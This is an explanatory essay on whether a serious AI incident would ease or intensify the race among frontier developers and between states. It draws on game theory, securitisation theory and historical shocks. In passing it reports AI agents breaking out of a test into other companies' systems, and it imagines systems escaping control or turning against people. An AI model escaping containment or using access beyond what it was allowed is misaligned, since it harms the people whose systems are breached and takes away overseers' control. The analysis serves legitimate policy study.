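# Whether an AI crisis would ease or intensify competition among developers

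## What competitive pressure is and how a crisis could change it

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These frontier developers compete for customers, investors and researchers, while the governments of the United States and China compete for the lead in AI as a source of national power. Making an AI system safe takes time and money, and a developer that spends both while its rivals do not may fall behind. People who study AI policy disagree about how a serious accident would affect this competition. Some expect it to give everyone a reason, and perhaps a legal duty, to take more care, while others expect companies and governments to move faster in response.

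An AI crisis is an incident involving AI that is serious and public enough to change what developers or governments are willing to do. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, describes several possible forms in his chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Opposing automated weapons might escalate a clash before any human could intervene. A state might attack a rival to stop it gaining a decisive AI capability. Someone might use AI to carry out a catastrophic biological attack or cyberattack, or humans might lose control of an advanced system.

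A warning shot is a limited, survivable AI disaster or near-disaster that reveals a larger danger. The EA Forum's *Warning shot*, an entry in an online reference work on large-scale risks, defines the term more narrowly, as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparable) by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. Under that definition, a disaster counts as a warning shot only if it has this good result. Whether a disaster makes people more careful is in dispute, so the first, neutral definition is more useful.

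### Competitive pressure and the alignment tax

Competitive pressure is the loss a developer or state expects if it delays or spends on safety while its rivals do not. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives what is still the basic account of how it works between companies. Each company wants to place as high as it can in the race. If one gains speed by spending less on safety testing, its expected place improves and its rivals' places get worse, which gives them a reason to cut their own spending. Once they have all cut, they are in roughly the same places as before, but they are all building riskier systems. This is a "race to the bottom", and every company would prefer that none had cut.

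Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers have made safety failures expensive for the companies. They expect those forces to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it, and a big enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

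Askell and colleagues' argument depends on there being a real advantage in coming first. They concede that there may not be one, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. Still, by 2025 there were signs of the pressure they described. Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had each written into their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers were getting days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He acknowledges that better testing procedures explain part of that change.

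The alignment tax is the extra time or money a developer spends, or the performance it gives up, to make an AI system safe. ("Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend.) The earliest use of the phrase recorded in Wiktionary is from a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, describes two extremes. With no tax, a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to build the unsafe one. With a maximum tax, making the system safe leaves it useless. Real cases presumably lie in between.

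The cost of a safety measure can depend heavily on what a rival does, as an invented example shows. Two developers of equal size are about to release new models. Each earns $100 million a month from its existing model and expects the new one to add $10 million a month. A safety measure would cost $30 million in staff and computing and delay the release by three months. If one developer waits alone, its rival has the better product for those three months and takes half of the waiting developer's existing business, worth $50 million a month. Most of those customers return once the delayed model is released, but the rival keeps $10 million a month of that business for another year.

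| Cost to a developer that waits three months | Rival also waits | Rival releases at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff and computing | $30 million | $30 million |
| Added income forgone | $30 million | $30 million |
| Business lost during the delay | none | $150 million |
| Business the rival keeps for the next year | none | $120 million |
| Total | $60 million | $330 million |

The developer pays the $60 million alignment tax whatever the rival does. The competitive pressure is the whole $330 million, most of which exists only because the rival went ahead.

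Now suppose the measure would remove a 5% chance of an accident that would cost the developer $2 billion. Avoiding that risk is worth $100 million on average. That is more than the $60 million the measure costs each developer if both adopt it, but less than the $330 million it costs a developer that adopts it alone. So both skip it, although each would be $40 million better off if both adopted it. Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma.

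A crisis could change this calculation in several ways. It could raise managers' estimate of the chance of an accident, but that estimate would have to rise from 5% to above 16.5% before either developer would wait alone. It could lead to a law binding both developers, which would immediately reduce the cost of waiting to $60 million, even if nobody's estimate of the danger changed. It could also make the better model more valuable, for example if armed forces began to buy it. A developer would then lose more by waiting alone, and its managers would have to think an accident even more likely before they chose to wait.

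Askell and colleagues argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when the losses from everyone's carelessness are high ("shared downside") and when a company that cooperates alone has little to lose ("low exposure"). A frightening accident raises the shared downside, but it doesn't lower a company's exposure unless it also changes what rivals do.

### Companies and states

Companies compete with one another, and so do states. Governments can order all the companies to wait, but states have no such authority above them.

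Companies and states face different obstacles to cooperation. Companies that agree to test jointly or share safety information may run into antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from colluding. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this risk may deter even demonstrably beneficial collaboration. Between states, the main obstacle is cheating. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, warns that a country could sign a safety agreement and secretly break it through classified programmes or private companies.

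Employees of the frontier developers described both levels of pressure in a statement published in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test and into other companies' systems. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The full text, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, describes each company and each country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing", the companies' word for deliberately slowing the improvement of AI capabilities, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

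By September the two levels of competition were visibly diverging. Pachocki wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Two days later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported both remarks. They conflict less than they seem to, because one event, or even one policy, can ease competition between companies and intensify it between states. An American law that required three months of testing would keep OpenAI from losing customers to Anthropic while it tested. The law would not constrain a Chinese developer, and could well make officials more anxious about what that developer was doing during those three months.

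### What "slowing the race" can mean

Competition among AI developers involves three quantities that can change independently: how fast capabilities advance, how much developers spend on safety, and how much a developer loses if it waits while others continue. People arguing about the race tend to conflate them.

After an accident, a company might double its safety staff and also order more computing power to keep its lead, increasing both its safety spending and its speed. Another company might stop training new models for a while. This would slow its progress, but it would still lose as much as before by waiting alone, or lose more each week as rivals moved on. If someone invented a cheaper way of testing models, safety could improve while spending on it fell. Askell and colleagues make the related point that companies can agree on a common level of safety and still compete just as hard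 in research.

The best indicator of whether a change will last is probably how much a developer would lose by waiting while its competitors continue. If a developer slows down out of fear but that potential loss hasn't changed, it still has a reason to speed up again once the fear fades.

### The two expectations

The first expectation is that a disaster would let developers be cautious without falling behind rivals, because everyone would have to be cautious. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the head of one leading AI company regarded a disaster on the scale of the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident as the best case, because it "would get governments to regulate". Gardels relays the executive's reasoning in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. A chief executive who held back a product until it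 was safe would lose the company's investors and then the job, so only government can stop the race. The executive did not expect government to act without a disaster, and thought the alternative was a later and much larger catastrophe that might be irreversible.

The online essay *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* reaches a similar conclusion from the history of the American nuclear industry. No deaths have been conclusively linked to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, yet the essay says it led to regulation so heavy that new plants stopped making economic sense. The essay also argues that the world would not ignore an AI disaster as it ignored the lessons of COVID-19, because a pandemic looks like an act of nature, while an AI accident would give the public a large, unpopular industry to blame. One reader objected that military uses of nuclear technology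 had largely escaped the pressure that fell on power stations. Another expected that after a crackdown new projects would start up in other countries or in secret.

The second expectation is that people will see the disaster as proof of the technology's power, or of the threat from a rival, and will speed up development. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. The AI companies respond by calling for more AI, sooner. They argue either that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and they must rush ahead to build better defences, or that the terrorist could trick the system only because it was not intelligent enough.

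Fear of losing can also drive competition between states. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that an OpenAI researcher, Alex Zhao, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. People who expect this usually cite Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans into a space race in 1957.

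Few people hold either view without qualification. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that politicians might use even a minor AI disaster to ban the most dangerous research, provided they had laid the groundwork beforehand. They also take seriously the possibility that little would change. According to one reply to the Three Mile Island essay, a warning shot could plausibly either delay or hasten the arrival of very powerful AI. People also disagree about whether a faster race would be worse. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period in which states cannot tell how advanced their rivals are, and that quick and reasonably open progress could be safer. Brundage, whose chapter follows hers in the RAND collection, considers the speed itself the danger.

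### Why the answer matters for expensive safety methods

Some protections are too costly for any one developer to adopt today, such as holding a finished model back for months of outside testing or guarding models against theft by foreign intelligence services. According to Brundage, RAND researchers judged the leading companies to be years away from that level of security. Christiano's work suggests that developers and governments can become willing to pay the alignment tax, or researchers can find ways to lower it.

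A crisis that eased competition would make developers more willing to adopt expensive safety methods, perhaps very suddenly. Researchers would then have good reason to work on those methods now, even if no developer would use them yet, so that something tested was ready when a law or a frightened board required it. If a crisis would instead intensify competition, those methods would go unused when they were most needed, and researchers would do better to work on protections that add so little expense and delay that a developer in a hurry would still use them. Since nobody knows which to expect, it seems sensible to do some of both, but the right balance depends heavily on which effect a crisis would have.

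### The kinds of evidence

Formal models, which treat the race as a game with fixed rewards, can show exactly when fear of disaster outweighs fear of losing, but their answers depend on their assumptions. The result of the invented example above would change if late customers returned at once, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much the first company to build a powerful AI system would gain.

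Past shocks, mainly from nuclear weapons, spaceflight and nuclear power, are real events with known outcomes, but there are so few that a writer can find one to suit almost any conclusion. Those who expect restraint cite Three Mile Island, and those who expect little or no response cite COVID-19. Yudkowsky and Soares use the attacks of September 11, 2001 to show that a shock can set off a forceful response against a largely unrelated target.

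The AI incidents of 2026 are the most direct evidence, but they are also the most recent, so there has been the least time to see their effects. It is also hard to tell how much people were reacting to an accident and how much to the power of the systems, because the incidents coincided with major technical advances. In the week of Pachocki's warning, OpenAI released a much stronger model and announced a proof of one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

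Insiders' statements about what they would do are another source of evidence. Insiders know the pressures best, but they also have a stake in how others see them, and some of the most striking testimony, such as Russell's account of the unnamed chief executive, is second-hand. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained in September 2026 that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

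## How the apparent cause of an incident shapes the response

After a serious AI incident, governments and companies act on what they believe caused it, though they may know very little in the first weeks. They blame someone, draw a general lesson and choose a remedy. At each step, they can treat the same event as a reason to be more cautious or to move faster.

### From event to response

The cause of an incident can stay in dispute for a long time. Donald Hobson, replying to the essay *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, imagines a nuclear warhead exploding in a city. Some experts think an AI hacked the control systems, while others suspect human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later there is a fairly convincing case that an AI did it, but the disaster is no longer news and nobody knows which AI was responsible. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological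 collapse*, an essay on the EA Forum, adds that political groups now get their news from such different sources that they may not hear the same warning.

People who agree on who caused an incident can still draw opposite lessons from it. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its model, Claude, to carry out most of a hacking operation. A critic might take that as a reason to stop releasing such models, but Anthropic argued that the abilities the attackers had exploited also made Claude crucial for defending against attacks. More generally, people may see an incident as an accident that shows the technology itself is dangerous to its users, which favours caution. Or they may see it as an advance that shows a rival is ahead or catching up, which favours speed.

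Politicians then have to choose a remedy, and when they are in a hurry they tend to use a proposal that someone has already written. *Preparing for a warning shot*, another EA Forum essay, explains that an incident helps such proposals because their advocates can ask a government to respond to a failure everyone has seen, rather than to act on a forecast, which governments are bad at.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers decide in advance which events count as incidents and report them promptly to a government agency, which would contain the damage and then strengthen the country's defences. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further and propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI while leaving today's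 safe applications available. A government that blamed one careless company might well adopt the reporting plan, but a government would probably consider the treaty only if it saw the technology itself as the danger.

Every explanation also benefits someone. A company whose system caused the damage would rather blame hackers, while its competitors might welcome rules that mainly burden that company. Arms manufacturers gain most if a foreign enemy is blamed. People who already want a particular remedy may therefore choose the explanation that supports it, as some American officials did when they used the September 11 attacks to justify invading Iraq.

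### One cyberattack and three culprits

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down fuel pipelines in the eastern United States for ten days. Criminals came close to this in 2021, without help from AI, when they held Colonial Pipeline's billing systems to ransom. The company stopped pumping, and drivers queued for petrol. In the hypothetical attack, investigators agree that an AI agent carried out most of it but disagree about who was behind it.

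| Who gets the blame | What the attack seems to prove | Likely remedies | Competition between companies | Competition between states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An American company whose system escaped its control | Developers cannot control what they build | Compulsory testing, liability for damage | Eases once rules bind everyone | Could go either way |
| A rival state that used AI deliberately | The rival is ahead, or soon will be | Retaliation, export controls, military AI | Probably intensifies | Intensifies |
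| Criminals who used a freely downloadable model | Powerful AI is in too many hands | Limits on publishing models, better cyber defence | Mixed | May ease slightly |

Blaming one American company for an incident could intensify competition at first, because that company would have to withdraw its product while its rivals kept selling theirs. The pressure would ease once a rule applied to all of them, as in the earlier hypothetical example. Making developers pay for the damage they cause would also help. In the formal model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a warning shot achieves little unless it leads to such measures. American rules would not bind Chinese developers, but officials in Beijing would know that a Chinese system could escape in the same way, so the two governments would have a shared risk to discuss.

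If a rival state were to blame, most of the anger would fall on its government, and little on AI. The armed forces would probably buy more AI, which would make any delay more harmful. Developers could ask for relief from safety rules by arguing that the country needed their work. Competition between companies might still ease if their own government felt threatened enough to merge their work into a single national project, even as the two states competed harder than before.

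Criminals might instead cause the incident with a model they had downloaded. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), it cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. A ban on publishing powerful models would relieve some of the competitive pressure on companies that sell access to their own models, by protecting them from free alternatives. But those companies would also be rushing to sell AI defences to frightened customers. The United States and China would probably find it easiest to cooperate in this case, because governments share an interest in stopping criminals. If the criminals had used a Chinese model, though, many Americans would blame China for the attack.

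A real attack may not fit a single row of the table. If a state stole a company's model and paid criminals to use it, all three explanations would be partly true. Officials would have some freedom to choose which explanation to stress, but they would have to choose quickly, because the public would probably form its view within days or weeks, long before investigators had finished.

### What a useful response would require

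Contributors to LessWrong have tried to work out in advance which incidents would lead to effective restraint. One list from that debate has eight conditions:

- The incident is likely to happen.
- It happens early enough for a response to make a difference.
- It makes a strong impression.
- It is sudden, since people get used to harm that grows slowly.
- It is unexpected, since people who saw it coming have no reason to change their minds.
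- People believe AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- It produces backlash, meaning hostility towards further AI development and not enthusiasm for it.
- Someone has a well-formed policy ready, and advocates in a position to promote it.

The last condition depends on preparation and hardly at all on the kind of incident. Of the others, the backlash condition is perhaps the hardest to meet. A cyberattack on a pipeline would certainly make an impression. Technical sophistication seems to matter less. In 2015 a more advanced attack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. But a pipeline attack would surprise few people, because experts have predicted such attacks for years, and the obvious response would be to buy AI systems for defence.

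A pandemic started with AI's help would be far more frightening, but the public might never learn of AI's role. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. A developer might not have kept the relevant conversations, or might prefer to hide them, and a careful attacker would spread the work over several accounts and models. Meanwhile, AI would probably be helping to fight the disease, which would make it more popular. Military uses are even less likely to produce hostility toward AI. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties among its personnel by up to 30%, and a public that sees machines destroyed in place of soldiers will want more machines.

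These conditions are demanding because the people who drew up the list want to halt work on the most powerful AI systems. A law requiring companies to report incidents would need much less public hostility to pass. An incident could fail to meet several of the conditions and still ease competition between companies if it led to a rule that bound them all.

### Whether people would learn the right lesson

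Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and they doubt that a disaster would teach people much about that danger. In *Will there be warning shots?* they argue that a superintelligence that turned against people would not make a clumsy mistake and leave them time to shut it down. They conclude that any disaster humanity survives will almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and that people will respond to that system's faults.

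They also do not expect the harm to grow in proportion to the danger, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They expect each incident to look slightly worse than the last, and escape attempts to become familiar well before one succeeds. Even a developer that wanted to learn from a failure might not be able to. NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes of the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew, but AI developers usually cannot find out why a model misbehaved, so they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

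Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence that a shock can fail to produce even an easy reform is COVID-19. Some laboratories do "gain-of-function" research, which makes viruses more lethal or contagious in order to study them. Experts could not rule out that a laboratory leak had started the pandemic. Few researchers do this work, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider its benefits negligible, so little would have been lost by banning it. In August 2025 the research was still going on around the world, largely unrestricted. They also thought that people had met the warning signs from AI itself with "a collective shrug", which now looks too strong given the employees' statement of July 2026.

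*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, written under the name "lc", argues that governments left American gain-of-function laboratories alone because nobody had blamed them for the pandemic. If the media could squarely blame a large technology company for millions of deaths, lc expects that AI research would nearly shut down. The response might be as clumsy as the one to September 11, with "a war in the wrong country", but it would be large and lasting. On this view, the public could react this strongly without understanding how the AI system went wrong, as long as it knew whose system it was.

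Commenters on the essay questioned whether AI would go the way of nuclear power, lc's main example. One of them, Bucky, noted that a country can prevent meltdowns on its own soil without help, whereas preventing a pandemic takes action across borders. All the public lost to nuclear rules was growth it never saw, while preparing for a pandemic takes visible public spending. AI falls somewhere between the two. Limits on it would be easier to pass because they would mostly reduce future growth that the public can't see, but they would have to cover several countries to work. Another commenter pointed out that regulation is hopeless if anyone can build dangerous AI on an old laptop, but could be surprisingly effective if only large companies can afford the specialised hardware. For now, the most powerful models do need enormous amounts of hardware. There was also a worry that Congress would write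 rules based on its own understanding of AI and might accidentally ban some of the most promising safety work.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rob Bensinger, whose reply drew the most votes, wrote that if a warning shot turned failure into success, it would be because the world was already very close to succeeding, and lc agreed. Bucky expected a large AI disaster to bring strong regulation and international agreements, but a small one to bring neither, and thought small ones more likely. The two sides also address different questions, since lc is predicting how much AI research would shrink, while Yudkowsky and Soares are asking whether the restrictions would cover the research they most fear. Both could be right, because a government might impose years of paperwork on every company that sells an AI product but barely restrict the training of more powerful models inside those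 companies.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Security arguments are especially powerful because a government that believes its survival is at stake can set aside objections that would normally stop it. Political scientists use the term "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Ole Wæver, one of a group of scholars known as the Copenhagen School, originated the theory and set it out with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in a 1998 book.

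Securitisation theorists start from the idea that some statements are also actions. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory* quotes their examples of placing a bet, making a promise and naming a ship. Calling something a threat to survival is also an act of this kind, but Floyd explains in *Security and the Environment* that the declaration is only a "securitising move", and that securitisation is complete when an audience accepts it. The issue then passes from normal politics to emergency politics, in which leaders can act quickly and without the usual rules. The theory takes no position on whether the threat is real.

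Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, list the parts of the process: a speaker who makes the claim, something supposedly under threat, something that supposedly threatens it, and an audience to persuade. After the pipeline attack, the president might be the speaker and the nation the thing under threat, whoever the culprit was, and only the source of the threat would differ. A president who named a rival state would use emergency powers to outdo it, while one who named uncontrolled AI could use the same powers to close data centres.

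After an AI crisis, the views of a few members of Congress or presidential advisers could matter more than public opinion. In 2003, British Prime Minister Tony Blair did not win public support for invading Iraq, but he got the approval he needed when Parliament voted for the war.

Floyd thinks the original theory neglects the motives of those who raise the alarm, and looks for clues to those motives in who benefits from the policies that follow. Under President Clinton, American officials described environmental damage as a threat to national security but did much less about it than their statements implied. Floyd concludes that the administration benefited and the public did not. The same test would work after an AI crisis. If AI companies had bigger contracts and fewer rules a year after the attack, but the pipelines were no safer, it would be reasonable to doubt that the aim had been to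 protect the pipelines.

Many attempts at securitisation fail, although scholars have mostly studied the ones that succeeded. In *Failed securitization*, Ruzicka (2019) suggests four reasons for failure. The speaker may not know how to make the case in that setting, or may lack authority. The issue may not lend itself to emergency treatment, or the audience may refuse to believe the claim. In 2014, many Liberians distrusted their government so much that they disbelieved its warnings about Ebola. Campaigners have tried for decades to have nuclear weapons and climate change treated as emergencies. Swift securitisation did not follow when American forces hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, though one might have expected it.

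People failed to unite against the common dangers of Ebola and climate change, so an AI accident may not bring restraint either. The Belgrade bombing suggests that even a direct clash between two powers need not start an emergency, so an AI incident between rivals may not intensify competition. Ruzicka points out that nobody has systematically counted the successes and failures, so there is no general success rate to apply to AI.

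### The Regulation Sacrifice

One security argument has shaped AI policy for years without a disaster to prompt it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Those who hold it think an extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. In Abiri's words, they want the country to "win first, tidy up later", writing the rules from a position of strength once its lead is secure.

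Abiri disputes the argument's three assumptions. The first is that a lead will last, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows developers down, but clear rules can help companies by making it clear what is required of them. The third is that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri thinks it makes the country less safe, because AI spreads so fast that adversaries and terrorists soon have the same technology without safeguards.

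Abiri believes the argument survives because it is useful to companies that would rather not have oversight and to politicians who like a simple story. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President J. D. Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". The same year, OpenAI told the US government that state laws might undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with federal agencies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), finds that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Abiri finds a comparable pattern in China, where leaders also describe AI as a contest between great powers. Beijing's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a licensing requirement from the draft but kept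 security assessments and strict control of content.

If Americans blamed a rival state for the pipeline attack, practised advocates could use this argument immediately. But it has not always won. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that without it the country would lose to China. *Regulating AI* (2026) records that Congress rejected the proposal, even though it came with a threat to withhold federal money from states that disobeyed. California and New York then passed their own safety laws. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), California's law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report the most dangerous incidents within 24 hours. In terms of securitisation theory, the speakers had plenty of authority but still failed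 to persuade an important part of their audience.

Abiri's case against the first assumption also has a weakness. If rivals catch up within months, a national lead is worth less, so governments have less reason to race and the security argument for deregulation is weaker. But the same rapid catch-up adds to the commercial pressure on companies, because a company could lose its whole lead by spending a few extra months on testing. Even for governments, a short lead could be decisive if AI systems began to speed up AI research itself.

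Views on slowing AI development can change. In 2023 Dario Amodei told Congress that pausing American AI development would only hand power to adversaries, but three years later he signed the employees' statement on pacing.

### The partly alarmed government

According to "AGI awakeness valley of doom", an argument from the EA Forum, a government that takes AI more seriously does not always make people safer. As the US government becomes more "awake" to powerful AI, the argument goes, safety falls sharply before reaching its highest point. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do.)

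A government that has paid little attention to AI thinks of it as one industry among many. Voters worried about jobs, children or fraud can press it to regulate, and the rules slow developers down even if nobody involved has thought about superintelligence. As officials come to believe that AI could give one country a decisive advantage over all the others, those concerns start to look minor, and officials see China, rather than AI itself, as the threat to national survival. Restraint is least likely at this stage. A treaty becomes attractive once the government understands that a superintelligence could be as dangerous to the country that built it as to its enemies.

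This makes it more important what people blame for an incident. An attack by a rival state would alert the government to AI's power and push it to compete harder. An escape from an American laboratory might lead it to ease competition, provided that people saw the AI itself as the danger and did not blame "bad actors" or careless engineering. The argument also implies that people who alert governments to the power of AI may do harm if governments come to see that power but not the danger.

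This picture is flawed because "awakeness" combines several things, including how powerful officials expect AI to become, how urgent they think it is and whom they fear. A government could worry about losing control of AI without ever having believed in a decisive advantage, and so never enter the valley. There may be two kinds of alarm, one about rivals and one about the technology, and officials can feel both at once. A government alarmed about China would also not necessarily get its way, as the defeat of the ban on state laws showed.

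National security concerns can also support restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers an American crash programme to build superintelligence. If Chinese spies can steal the results, China gets the same technology and the United States gains no lead. If they cannot, China may see the programme as a threat to its existence and attack it. Either way, the paper argues, the United States would do better to avoid the race. This conclusion depends on uncertain judgements, and a government that trusted its own secrecy and thought China would never risk a war over a data centre would have little reason to accept it.

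## What game theory says about racing after a disaster

Game theorists analyse a race by listing what each player would gain or lose under every combination of choices. They then look for an equilibrium, a combination in which no player could gain by changing only its own choice.

David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a disaster, however terrible, does not by itself give a self-interested player any reason to slow down. Other modellers start from similar assumptions and find that a large enough danger makes restraint possible. The results differ mainly because the players have different choices in each model, and above all because in some models both players can wait.

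### Why a worse disaster may not slow anyone

Tan's model has two states competing to deploy AGI. The value of AGI to whoever controls it, V, tends to grow as the technology improves, and each state must decide how large V has to be before it deploys. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs the leader an amount I. With probability π the AGI is safe, and the follower gets a share S of its value while the leader keeps the rest. Otherwise there is a disaster, which costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

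Leader: L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: F = SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because a state can't escape a global catastrophe by having stayed out of the race. When a state asks whether it would rather lead or follow, it subtracts one line from the other and the term disappears:

L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I

Leading is better once this is above zero, which happens when V passes the preemption threshold:

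V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D is nowhere in this formula. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

A state could instead ask whether deployment is worth it at all, meaning whether L is above zero. That gives the survival threshold, which does depend on D:

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose deployment costs 10 (in billions of dollars, say), the winner takes everything (so S = 0), and AGI has an 80% chance of being safe.

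| | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preemption threshold, V_P | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Survival threshold, V_S | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| Gap, V_S − V_P | 25 | 250 |

Between the two thresholds a state deploys although it expects to lose by it, because it expects to lose even more if its rival deploys first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". It grows with D, so the gap has to be V_S − V_P. (Proposition 3 of the paper has the subtraction the wrong way round, which would make the gap negative and shrinking.)

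In this basic version of the model, a tenfold increase in the cost of disaster doesn't change V_P, so a disaster neither slows the race nor speeds it up. It only lowers the expected payoff for everyone in the race.

Tan applies the result to warning shots, such as a trading agent setting off a market crash or an AI system cutting power to hospitals to balance the grid. Governments might well raise their estimate of D after such an event, but Tan expects the fear of coming second to stay as strong unless they also change the payoffs.

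The cancellation depends on the disaster hurting both sides equally. That is a fair assumption about human extinction but a poor one about most warning shots, which are limited by definition. Suppose the leader would lose 150 from an accident and the follower only 100, because it would happen in the leader's own hospitals and power stations. The shared 100 cancels, but the other 50 stays in the leader's calculation and doubles V_P to 25. Tan's assumption fits companies even less well, since the one at fault may lose business to its rivals.

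### The saviour premium

A disaster can speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Letting the rival go first then means accepting a higher chance of disaster, and the worse the disaster would be, the stronger the case for getting there first. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". It equals D(π_self − π_rival), where π_self is the chance that a player's own AGI would be safe and π_rival the chance that its rival's would be. In a winner-takes-all race, the premium lowers the preemption threshold to:

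(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

If a state gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's a 70% chance, and D is 50, going first reduces the risk by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth 5, which offsets half the cost of deployment and lowers the threshold from 12.5 to 6.25. If D were 100, the threshold would fall to zero, and the state would deploy even a worthless AGI to stop its rival from deploying one.

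If both states reason this way, both thresholds fall, although at least one state must be wrong. Tan finds the same thinking in companies. Elon Musk, for example, presented his company xAI as a corrective to the unsafe systems he expected OpenAI and Google to build.

The premium also depends on whose system failed. Suppose D is again 50, and an accident lowers everyone's estimate of one developer's safety from 80% to 70% while its rival's stays at 80%. That developer's threshold is now about 21.4, because letting its rival go first would be safer, but the rival's threshold drops to 6.25. The race may therefore end sooner, even though one developer has become more cautious.

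### When an accident makes AI look less safe

Tan treats a warning shot as news about D. A real accident would probably also change people's estimate of π, since it would involve a system that its makers had thought safe enough to use. Unlike D, π is in the formula for V_P, so if both sides halve their estimate of π from 80% to 40%, V_P doubles from 12.5 to 25. The winner collects the prize only if the AGI is safe but pays for deployment either way, so the prize has to be twice as large to justify going first.

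So under Tan's formula, a warning shot can delay deployment without any new law, but the delay may not be long enough to make deployment worthwhile. With D at 100, the same loss of confidence raises V_S from 37.5 to 175 and the gap between the thresholds from 25 to 150. Both sides would wait longer before deploying, but their expected loss when they did could be much larger.

Doubt about safety also has little effect when the prize is huge. With S at zero, a state would rather lead whenever πV is greater than I. If AGI is worth 1,000 and costs 10 to deploy, the chance of safety would have to fall below 1% before any state preferred to follow. Doubt is more likely to change a company's decision about its next product, which may be worth only slightly more than it costs.

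The two effects of an accident can offset each other exactly. In the saviour example, where the threshold was 6.25, halving both estimates of safety raises it to 18.75. If the accident also triples D from 50 to 150, the threshold returns to 6.25. Whether people become more cautious depends on which effect is stronger, doubt about their own systems or fear of their rival's.

### If both sides could wait

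Tan compares leading with following but leaves out the case where neither side deploys. Suppose V is 20, which is inside the suicide region, and the payoff is zero if both sides wait.

| | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy first | −14 | −194 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −20 | −200 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

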